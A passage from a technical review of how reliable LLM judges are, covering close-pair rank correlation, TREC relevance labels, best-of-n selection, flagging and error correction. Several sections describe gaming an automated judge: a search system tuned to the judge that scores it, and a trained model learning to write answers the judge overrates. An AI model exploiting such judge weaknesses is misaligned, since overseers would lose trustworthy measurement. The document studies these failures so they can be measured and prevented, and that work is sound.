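Xu and colleagues took Chatbot Arena's ratings as the human ranking and estimated the typical gain that recent papers report on each evaluator, which was 0.5 points on MT-Bench and 2 points on the others. The table compares tau over all pairs with tau over pairs whose scores differ by less than the typical gain. The last column converts the second tau into the approximate share of close pairs that the evaluator orders as people do. They left out WildBench, the eighth evaluator, because it had too few close pairs.

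| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 66% |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 43% |
| Arena Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 67% |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 54% |

MixEval-Hard, the harder version of a benchmark that combines existing ones, has one of the two highest correlations over all pairs, so someone choosing an evaluator by its published correlation would rank it near the top. But its correlation over close pairs is one of the lowest. The length-corrected AlpacaEval does better when the gap is larger, with a tau of 0.52 on pairs within 5 points and 0.73 on pairs within 10, so a developer who gains 10 points has much more reason to believe the result than one who gains 2.

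The smallest margins give erratic results. On pairs within 0.3 points, MixEval-Hard has a tau of −1, which would mean that it ordered every such pair wrongly, but there were probably very few pairs that close. Arena's voters may also have been unable to order some of the close pairs reliably, and no judge could be expected to match a human ordering that is partly luck. Unreliable human orderings probably aren't the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues left out pairs with overlapping human confidence intervals and still found a sharp decline.

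The two studies also define a close pair differently. Gao and colleagues chose pairs with close human ratings, which tests whether a judge can separate systems that are similar in quality. Xu and colleagues chose pairs with close scores from the evaluator itself. A developer sees only those scores, so the second test is closer to the problem of deciding whether a 2-point gain is real.

Neither test quite matches the situation of a developer comparing two versions of one model, because systems with similar scores on a public leaderboard often come from different companies. Two versions of one model tend to write similarly, so a judge's bias toward a certain style would affect both about equally and might largely cancel out. But their answers may also be so similar that the judge has difficulty telling which is better. Nobody can tell from leaderboard data which effect is larger.

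### What a reference model can measure

AlpacaEval and Arena Hard save money by comparing every system with a single reference model. But if the reference is much stronger than two systems, both lose nearly every comparison, so their win rates hardly differ.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much information this loses. Suppose system A has a strength of 3 and system B a strength of 2, so A beats B 60% of the time. Against a reference midway between them, A wins about 55% of comparisons and B about 45%. Against a reference with a strength of 60, A wins 4.8% and B 3.2%. Win rates near zero vary less by chance, which partly offsets the smaller gap, but the evaluator still needs almost seven times as many prompts to separate A from B with the same confidence.

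Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in about 55,000 published human votes from Arena, covering 64 models. They used each of the ten models that appeared most often as a reference, ranked the other models by their win rate against it, and compared the result with Arena's own ranking, which uses comparisons between all the models. The best reference, Claude Instant 1, gave a tau of 0.58. The worst was the early GPT-4 Turbo model that AlpacaEval uses as its reference, which gave 0.40.

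Each of these rankings uses only about 3,400 to 7,400 of the 55,000 votes, so chance must account for some of the disagreement. But chance doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo did worst, because it had the most votes of the ten.

Xu and colleagues then divided the models into four tiers by their Arena rating and measured how far each reference misplaced the models in each tier. References generally did best with models near their own level. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the ten references for the top tier but did worse on the others.

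The pattern was much less clear with an AI judge. Xu and colleagues repeated AlpacaEval's procedure with 20 reference models and 46 systems. The average tau over all pairs was between 0.71 and 0.75 whichever tier the references came from, and on pairs within 2 points of each other it was between −0.01 and 0.14. References from the weakest tier gave the lowest correlation over all pairs but misplaced models the least within the tiers. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single reference works only for part of the capability range, but their evidence for this comes mainly from the human votes. They found no clear rule for choosing a reference for AI judges.

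Using several references may help. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 requests from real users, averages results from a strong, a middling and a weaker reference. On pairs of models within 2 points of each other, its combined score had a tau of 0.46, while none of the three references alone had a tau above 0. But the model scores listed in the paper show that the 0.46 comes from just 11 pairs, of which WildBench ordered eight correctly. With so few pairs, the true share ordered correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%. WildBench also needs three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues mixed references in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, the results did not consistently improve.

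### Search engines and the top of the leaderboard

A second body of evidence comes from search evaluation, where AI judges label how relevant a passage is to a query. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling tool of the same name, based on a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

At TREC 2024, NIST assessors labelled the passages for 27 queries by hand, and UMBRELA labelled the same passages using GPT-4o. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) scored 77 sets of search results with the human labels and again with UMBRELA's. It used three measures. Two give higher scores to systems that put the most relevant passages near the top, one using the first 20 results and the other the first 100. The third, recall, is the share of all relevant passages that the system finds in its first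 100 results.

| Measure | Tau, averages over all queries | Tau, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality, first 20 results | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Ranking quality, first 100 results | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement among the best systems. When systems were scored on their first 20 results, tau was about 0.85 for the top 60 systems but 0.51 for the top 20, so human and AI labels ordered about a quarter of the pairs among the top 20 differently. These pairs make up only about 7% of all pairs, but roughly 30% of those that UMBRELA got wrong. UMBRELA's top system ranked fifth under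 the human labels, and the top system under the human labels ranked sixth under UMBRELA.

Mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most to researchers, who publish new search methods by showing that they beat the best existing ones. But the fall from 0.89 to 0.51 could happen even if UMBRELA judged good and bad systems equally accurately, because the top 20 are closer together and so harder to put in order, as in the example with five pairs. With only 27 human-labelled queries, the human order of the top systems is also uncertain, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge.

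### The case for AI labels

Upadhyay and colleagues published their study before this criticism, but several of their results bear on it. Clarke and Dietz's reanalysis used the measure on which human and AI labels agreed least, but the correlation over all systems was 0.93 or 0.94 on the other two. Even with a third of the queries, the rankings stayed fairly similar, with an average tau of 0.77 for the first 20 results. Having people do part of the labelling didn't help. When assessors labelled only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, tau between their ranking and UMBRELA's was 0.89, and when they corrected UMBRELA's labels it was 0.87.

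The human labels also contain mistakes. For a query about why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked the passage as irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with UMBRELA. But they found more cases in which UMBRELA graded a passage too highly because it drew an inference that people would think unwarranted.

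The study lacks a second set of human labels for the same queries, as they acknowledge. Voorhees found a mean tau of 0.94 between rankings based on different assessors, and Parry and colleagues found about 0.88 on newer data, so 0.89 is close to what one might get by replacing one assessor with another. Nobody knows how well two assessors would have agreed on the top 20 systems at TREC 2024. If the tau between their rankings would also have been about 0.5, then Clarke and Dietz's figure reflects how close the systems were more than how well UMBRELA judges.

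*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found a similar weakness in five earlier TREC collections. With average precision as the measure, tau between human and AI rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but a version of tau that gives more weight to mistakes near the top ranged from 0.49 to 0.72. Some systems moved more than 40 places between the two rankings.

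Otero and colleagues also asked whether the human and AI labels support the same conclusions about pairs of systems. Using the same number of queries for both sets of labels, they tested each pair for a statistically significant difference in average precision and in a measure of ranking quality. Of the pairs that did not differ significantly under the human labels, 36% to 72% did under the AI labels. A researcher who relied on the AI labels would often claim an improvement that the human labels did not support.

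Not all of the cases that Otero and colleagues call false positives are errors. A test on only 43 to 82 human-labelled queries can easily miss a real difference. The AI labels also covered different queries from the human labels, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if humans had labelled both sets.

Adding more queries can't address the criticism that the evaluation is circular. A search system can use an AI judge to reorder its results before returning them, and if the evaluation uses the same judge, the system gets a high score for agreeing with it. Clarke's team submitted a system to TREC 2024 to demonstrate this. It collected results from 15 simpler systems, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

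Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did something similar, by sorting all the submitted results by UMBRELA's labels. This improved the systems' scores under the human labels, so UMBRELA's labels do contain useful information. But they were no longer much use for ranking the systems. Tau with the human ranking fell to 0.63 for the top 60 and 0.44 for the top 20. Among the top five it was −0.40, so UMBRELA ordered seven of the ten pairs wrongly. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

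Only the systems had changed, not the judge. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, therefore argues that a high correlation is evidence of a judge's reliability only for systems like those in the test, and that evaluators need fresh human labels each time the systems change. The simulation is an extreme case because every system used exactly the labels that would later determine its score. Balog and colleagues provide weaker evidence of the same problem without such copying. They found that AI judges significantly favoured search systems that use language models to order their results.

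### Nine systems, 36 pairs

Many studies of AI judges compare only a handful of systems, which makes tau a coarse measure. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/36, or 0.056. The highest possible values are therefore 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83, and a judge with a tau of 0.89 reverses just one pair fewer than a judge with 0.83. Each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2 when there are five systems, but by only 0.001 with the 63 systems in JuStRank.

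With so few pairs, random errors and bias can produce the same value. Suppose the nine systems consist of four near-equal pairs and one system on its own. A judge that guesses the order within each pair will get two pairs wrong on average, for a tau of 0.89, though tau can range from 0.78 to 1 by chance. Another judge makes no random errors but is biased against one system's style and ranks it two places too low, which also reverses two pairs and gives a tau of 0.89.

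Tau cannot distinguish a judge that makes random errors from one that is biased against a particular system, which is why Han and Kim's comparison with simulated judges could not rule out random error. Repeating the test on new prompts can help, because random errors tend to reverse different pairs of systems each time, while a bias against one system will keep pushing it down the ranking.

Even a perfect rank correlation gives little information about individual verdicts. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite research on conversational systems in which the system-level rank correlation was exactly 1, while agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. They recommend always reporting both. Random errors can cancel, so low agreement on labels doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the ranking would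 hold up with other systems.

A correlation computed from few systems or few human ratings also has a wide margin of error, which papers often omit. For one version of ROUGE on SummEval's 16 systems, the 95% interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues narrowed such intervals by automatically scoring each system on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 that people had rated. The intervals shrank by 51% on average for SummEval but by only 16% for REALSumm. Automatic scores are easy to collect at this scale, but the uncertainty in the human ratings remains.

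### Measures that expose the problem

The simplest remedy is to report tau for close pairs alongside tau for all pairs, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend. In the example with five close pairs, the expected tau would be 0.89 over all 45 pairs and 0 over the close ones. Evaluators should also report the number of close pairs, because a result from 11 pairs means much less than one from several hundred.

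People are also least reliable at ordering close pairs. To address this, Gao and colleagues leave out pairs with overlapping confidence intervals. This rule is strict, since two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is statistically significant. It also discards many of the close pairs that the test is meant to examine.

Evaluators can keep these pairs by giving each one a weight that reflects how sure the human order is. Let *q* be the confidence that the system people seem to prefer really is better, for instance the share of random resamples of the votes in which it stays ahead. A weight of 2*q* − 1 is then 0 for a pair that the votes can't separate and 1 for a pair whose order is certain:

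weighted accuracy = total weight of the pairs the judge orders correctly / total weight of all pairs

The penalty a judge receives for disagreeing with a human order grows with the confidence in that order. It is almost zero at 55% confidence and large at 99%.

Weighting doesn't correct for choosing systems that are easy to rank. If people are 95% sure of the order within each of the five pairs and certain of the order in every other pair, the coin-tossing judge has a weighted accuracy of about 95%, compared with 94% without the weights. Its failure shows only if the evaluator calculates weighted accuracy separately for the close pairs, where the judge scores 50%.

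Win-rate error measures something that rankings leave out altogether, which is how large the judge thinks the differences are:

win-rate error = average over pairs of |judge's win rate − human win rate|

If people prefer A to B in 55% of comparisons and the judge does so in 90%, the judge ranks the two correctly but overstates A's win rate by 35 points. A developer might then pay for a larger model whose improvement users would hardly notice. JuStRank showed that a judge can have large win-rate errors and still rank systems well, so win-rate error is a poor guide for someone who only needs the order.

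The direction of the errors can help to reveal bias, but evaluators first have to allow for the judge's decisiveness, as Gera and colleagues did, and for noise in the human votes. With 100 votes for each pair, the human win rates would differ from a perfect judge's by about 4 percentage points on average through chance alone.

All these measures need many human votes on similar systems, and few existing datasets have them. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that people should compare similar systems directly instead of rating a varied set one at a time. A pair that people split 55 to 45 would need about 380 votes to have even a 50% chance of reaching the usual significance threshold, so 50 such pairs would need about 19,000 votes. Even then, the estimated share of close pairs that the judge orders correctly would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

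## Which level matters when a judge picks, approves or flags a single answer?

Instance-level agreement matters here, because the judge's mistakes on individual answers don't cancel out as they can in an average. If a judge approves a harmful answer for one user and blocks a good one for another, its overall approval rate may be right, but both users get the wrong result. A judge that picks the best answer only has to rank answers to the same prompt, while one that approves or flags answers has to apply the same standard across prompts.

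### Picking uses only the differences within a prompt

To test a judge for best-of-n selection, an evaluator compares the judge's scores with reference scores from a more trusted source, such as human raters. Landesberg splits each score into the prompt's average and the answer's difference from that average, and only the difference affects which answer the judge picks. If the judge gave ten more points to every answer to an easy question, it would still pick the same answer.

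A formula shows how much each part contributes to the pooled correlation. Let *B* be the share of the variation in a set of scores that lies between prompts, and *W* the share that lies within them, with *J* for the judge and *R* for the reference. Then

pooled correlation = √(B_J × B_R) × correlation of averages + √(W_J × W_R) × correlation of remainders

Landesberg measured these quantities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the answers, one of them under different instructions, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. These shares help explain why the judge's pooled correlation was 0.47 but its within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

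With these values, the formula gives a contribution of about 0.41 of the 0.47 from the prompt averages and only 0.06 from the remainders. A judge that could not tell which answer to a prompt was better would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one that ordered the answers to each prompt perfectly might reach only 0.63.

To see what the judge was worth as a selector, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

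recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

The judge recovered 21.0%. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

If scores follow a bell curve and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. With a correlation of 0.27, an answer that the judge scores one standard deviation above the prompt's average is, on average, 0.27 standard deviations above it on the reference scale. The judge's favourite is on average as many standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale as the truly best answer is on the reference scale, so picking it gains 27% of what a perfect judge would gain.

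Landesberg also tested five named judges on 500 of the prompts, and each one's recovery was within six percentage points of this prediction.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

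The five judges rank in almost the same order on all three measures, so pooled correlation would have been a fair guide to which one to use, though a poor guide to how much any of them would help.

Pooled correlation can also rise without any gain in recovery. Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, without changing their order. Pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed because the answers to each prompt were still ranked the same way.

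The choice of candidates also affects these figures. The dataset has a fifth answer to each prompt, which the model was instructed to make unhelpful. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. A bad candidate inflates these figures much as a wide range of systems inflates a rank correlation.

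Developers who use best-of-n usually draw all the candidates from one model, so the answers are more alike than those in the main test. In a pilot that drew candidates this way, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very uncertain.

### Where the reference scores came from

The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, but the reference scores are probably not human votes. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge and takes the reference scores from an existing dataset, without saying who or what produced them. The dataset appears to be the one from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which uses Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. In that paper, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which is about 16 times cheaper. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood,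 2026), which reanalyses a small public sample of the data, describes the two roles the same way.

The main result therefore probably shows how well GPT-4.1-nano predicts GPT-5's scores, rather than how well GPT-5 predicts human preferences. Other figures in Landesberg's paper fit this reading. When GPT-5 scored answers in a separate test on 40 prompts, it recovered 80% of the possible gain, which would be surprising if it had recovered only 21% in the main study. GPT-5.2 also tops the table of five judges, perhaps partly because a closely related model produced the reference scores.

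The argument that selection uses only the remainders still holds, because it is arithmetic, but the 21% is weak evidence of how satisfied people would be with the judge's picks. A test on 512 mathematics problems avoids this difficulty because its reference is whether the answer is correct. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. These are closer together than in the main study, as the formula predicts, because only 30% of the variation in correctness lay between problems. The judge still recovered only 30% of the possible gain.

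### Ties, and whether direct comparison removes them

A judge that gives two answers the same score can't choose between them. In Landesberg's main test, 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Where the scores differed, the judge was right about 68% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers its accuracy across all pairs to 55%.

The judge's habit of giving the same few scores is a more likely cause than its coarse scale, which Landesberg blames because the judge used only about 20 different scores. In his own simulation, with the judge's underlying error held fixed, recovery fell only from 58% on a continuous scale to 55% on a 20-level one, and even five levels gave 41%. In Sood's sample, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 out of 1. When two answers came from the same model under the same instructions, 12 of 14 pairs tied, compared with 2 of 20 pairs in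 which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. So some ties are harmless, because the answers are about equally good.

One remedy is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg did this for 7,000 pairs, and the results look impressive.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right, with ties as coin tosses | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

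On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so the judge apparently could distinguish many of these answers when it had to choose between them.

The uncertainty about the judge's identity matters more here than elsewhere in the study. Landesberg says GPT-5 made the direct comparisons. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, the jump from 21% to 61% reflects a change of judge as well as a change of question, and GPT-5 also produced the reference scores.

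In two stricter tests, the same judge did both tasks, and direct comparison did worse than scoring. Each prompt had four answers, and the judge either scored each one or compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26% with scores to 12% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the word fragments providers charge for). The samples are small, but the results are a good reason not to expect the 61% elsewhere.

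### Is the judge's pick better than the model's first answer?

Recovery measures a judge against a random pick. A developer without a judge could instead use the "greedy" answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. This answer tends to be better than one sampled at random, and it doesn't require extra drafts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, used the greedy answer as the baseline for JETTS, a benchmark of judges that help a model while it is answering. In the part on selection, ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters each chose among ten answers from the same model, one greedy and nine sampled. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and following instructions. The score is

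helpfulness = (performance with judge's picks − greedy performance) / (best possible performance − greedy performance)

A negative score means that the developer would have done better without the judge.

| Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
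| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random pick | −0.193 |

Every judge in the table beat a random pick, so each had some ability to rank answers to the same prompt. Two of them still made the results worse, because they often replaced a good greedy answer with a worse one. With a random pick as the baseline, as in Landesberg's study, the best judge recovered roughly 31% of the possible gain.

The two Skywork judges differ by only 4 percentage points on RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, but the larger one was over four times as helpful in JETTS. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because it pairs answers from different models, which a judge can often tell apart by style. Answers from the same model offer fewer such clues. An instance-level test can therefore mislead if its pairs differ from those the judge will face.

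The judges helped most with instructions, less with mathematics, and mostly made results worse on code. On instructions, they helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answers are good, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed the instructions. This makes the result for instructions less encouraging. On the two sets of mathematics problems where Zhou and colleagues could count final answers, no judge reliably beat choosing the most common answer, which requires no judge.

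Direct comparison worked better than separate ratings on almost every dataset, contrary to the results of Landesberg's stricter tests. But comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 comparisons, while rating them separately takes only ten ratings. The judges rated so leniently on a five-point scale that many answers tied for first, and some judges regularly gave all ten the same high mark. Zhou and colleagues warn that performance could then range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on how the ties are broken. But those extremes would require bad or good luck on every prompt. Over hundreds of prompts, breaking ties at random would give close to average performance, which was usually worse than direct comparison.

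### When most flags are wrong

A judge that approves or flags answers scores them one at a time and compares each score with a fixed threshold. The judge's average score on each prompt matters here, because a judge that scores all medical answers ten points too low will flag too many of them, even if it agrees with people within each prompt. A high pooled correlation is not enough either. A safety judge might flag every answer to a dangerous question, including polite refusals, and its scores might still correlate well with human judgments across a mixture of dangerous and harmless questions.

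Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when bad answers are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, a judge that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 bad answers and 495 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the judge's 585 flags (15%) are correct. The judge agrees with the true labels on 95% of outputs, but its kappa is only 0.25.

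Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If the system blocks every flagged output, it blocks 495 good ones to stop 90 bad ones. If people review the flagged outputs instead, about one in every six or seven they read is bad, compared with one in a hundred overall, and they catch 90% of the bad outputs by reading 6% of the total. Only about 0.1% of the outputs that pass are bad, down from 1% before flagging.

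Validation studies often use samples in which the behaviour in question is much more common than in practice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, compared a judge's yes-or-no labels with the majority verdict of three people on 200 responses. The agent had held back in about 32% of them. The judge found every such case and raised four false alarms, so about 94% of its positive labels were right. The false alarms were about 3% of the responses in which the agent had not held back. If the agent had held back in only 1% of responses and both of the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 26% of its positive labels would be right.

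When a judge gives a score, its user can choose the threshold for flagging an output. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has its judges rate the severity of AI agents' actions from 1 to 10 instead of labelling them safe or dangerous. In the example above, a higher threshold might catch only 70 bad outputs but wrongly flag only 50 good ones, so 58% of its flags would be correct. That could suit automatic blocking, while a lower threshold would suit human review.

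Apollo Research lists Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models rarely useful as the only judge, because other models outperform them. The same two models were the best judges at ranking systems in Han and Kim's study. The tasks and competing judges differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the difference between system-level and instance-level evaluation alone. Still, a good record at ranking chatbots is a weak reason to trust a judge as a monitor.

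### Recovering the true rate from unreliable flags

The judge with 85% false alarms can still measure how often a system goes wrong. If *s* is the share of bad outputs that it flags and *f* the share of good ones, then

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it reverses the formula given earlier for a judge with two score levels.

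Suppose a second system produces 3% bad outputs. The judge flags 270 of its 300 bad outputs and 485 of its 9,700 good ones, a flag rate of 7.55%. The judge correctly ranks this system as worse than the first, even though 64% of these flags are also wrong. The second system's raw flag rate is only 1.3 times the first's, but its corrected rate is three times as high.

The correction assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for the outputs under test as for those on which the evaluator measured them. When bad outputs are rare, a small error in *f* greatly changes the estimate. If the judge's real false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 585 flags would imply that 2.2% of outputs were bad. If it were 6%, the formula would give a negative rate.

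Measuring *f* precisely enough takes many human labels. If people check 2,000 randomly chosen outputs, the margin of error on *f* is about 1 percentage point, and that alone gives the corrected rate a margin of about 1.1 points. Ignoring the judge and counting the bad outputs among the 2,000 would give a margin of only 0.4 points. Combining the labels and the flags optimally would give an estimate as precise as one from about 2,300 labels alone, by the earlier formula for the value of human labels.

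Comparing two systems is easier than measuring either one. The difference between their true rates is the difference between their flag rates divided by *s* − *f*, so an error in *f* that is the same for both nearly cancels. An evaluator who wrongly used 4% would still find a gap of about 2 points. But if the judge flags 7% of the first system's good outputs because of their style, that system's flag rate rises to 7.8% and it looks worse than the second. The correction can't detect this system-specific bias.

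Landesberg and Narayan found another weakness of the correction when they tested it on 9,999 Arena comparisons with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it magnifies any error in the measured rates when the judge is weak. In the flagging example *s* − *f* is 0.85, but it was about 0.41 in their experiment and only 0.05 for judging whether code works. On the Arena data, the correction's 95% margin of error was about 13.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for their own method, which uses the judge's numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

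That advantage depends on a representative sample of labels. When the first answer won in 30% or 70% of the labelled sample, compared with 51% of the test data, their method was off by about 14 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 1 point, because *s* and *f* don't depend on how common each outcome is.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 reference labels for each new system before reusing a correction. In their main experiment, a correction they had fitted to one model's answers worked for three similar systems but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and such a check caught the error. The same check would do little to detect rare faults, since 200 outputs with a 1% fault rate contain about two bad ones.

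When labels are scarce, an evaluator can rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate, *s* and *f* together from the small labelled set and the large set of flags. They restrict *s* and *f* to ranges that the labelled data support. This adds some bias if the ranges are wrong, but it makes the estimate vary less. A second version lets the error rates differ with the judge's confidence. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

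These methods improve the estimate of a system's failure rate. They don't reveal which 90 of the 585 flags are right.

### Letting the judge abstain

One way to improve single decisions is to accept only the judge's most certain verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) do this for judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They first run the judge on questions with known answers and record its uncertainty about each verdict. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance. They choose the cutoff that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target.

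Strict error targets require many test cases because a small sample can be free of errors by chance. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, one needs at least 59 accepted test cases with no errors. For a target of 1%, one needs at least 299.

When the judge is too uncertain, Badshah and colleagues have it search the web and judge again, and it abstains only if it is still too uncertain. With a target error rate of 20%, the judge Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on TriviaQA without a search. Across four sets of questions, the method kept errors at the target rate and let judges decide substantially more cases than they could without searching. A 20% error rate would be too high for many uses.

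The mathematical guarantee also depends on conditions. Cutoffs must be fixed in advance, and new cases must resemble the test cases. Trying many cutoffs to find the best one weakens the guarantee unless the evaluator uses a stricter version that the paper also provides. Most importantly for flagging, the guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together. The judge in the flagging example is wrong on only 5.05% of outputs, so it would meet a 6% error target without ever abstaining, yet 85% of its flags would be wrong. Someone who acts on flags needs a separate limit on the error rate among flags.

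Abstention also depends on how one measures certainty. Landesberg compared three measures on 490 pairs of answers and reports the accuracy of two. When the probabilities that the judge model assigned to its possible replies implied a 98% chance that the first answer was better, it was better only 61% of the time. When he asked the judge to state a probability, answers to which it gave an average 88% chance of being better were better 76% of the time. The stated probabilities were still too high, but closer to the actual rate.

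### Sending hard cases to someone else

A system can pass uncertain cases to people or to a stronger judge. In Landesberg's data, sending the cases where the top two answers had nearly the same score was hardly better than choosing cases at random. The judge's top score was a tie on 99% of the prompts in this test, so the gap between the top two answers was almost no help in choosing which cases to send.

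There is a more general problem. The expected benefit of sending a case on is

chance that the judge is wrong × loss in quality when it is wrong

If four answers are almost equally good, the judge may well pick the wrong one, but correcting that choice improves the result very little. A confident mistake can do much more harm.

Asking the judge for a range around each score worked better. Landesberg sent a quarter of 500 prompts to the reference scorer, which then picked the best answer.

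| How the prompts were chosen | Average quality of final answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 |
| Smallest gap between top two scores | 0.800 |
| Widest range stated by the judge | 0.808 |
| Best possible choice | 0.836 |

Using the stated ranges achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random choice. The ranges contained the reference score only 74% of the time, rather than the intended 95%, but help was still more valuable on the prompts with the widest ranges.

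Nobody in this experiment sent cases to people, and Badshah and colleagues also left out the cases on which their judge abstained. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because human reviewers also make mistakes and may make more of them on the hard cases a judge passes to them.

### Asking the judge again

Repeated judging is simpler. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and used the average. On 500 prompts, this reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and a gain that small could be partly luck. He estimated that repeating only the close cases would have raised accuracy to 51.0% with about twice as many calls to the judge as scoring every answer once.

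Repeating a judgment can remove only the errors that change between attempts. In the flagging example, a judge that always gave the same verdict would flag the same 585 outputs every time. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. Real judges share many mistakes, so a second one would usually remove fewer false flags, and it would still miss some of the bad outputs that the first had caught.

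## Which level matters when a judge's verdicts train a model?

Instance-level agreement matters more for training, because most training methods compare a model's answers to the same prompt and never rank whole models. But a judge's accuracy on single answers only partly predicts the result of training. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors mostly slow it down. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because the model can learn to write the kind of answer the judge overrates.

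### How verdicts become a training signal

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to use them to filter data. A developer has a model write many answers, keeps those the judge scores above some threshold, and trains on them as examples to imitate. As with flagging, a judge that marks all medical answers too low will keep most of them out of the training data.

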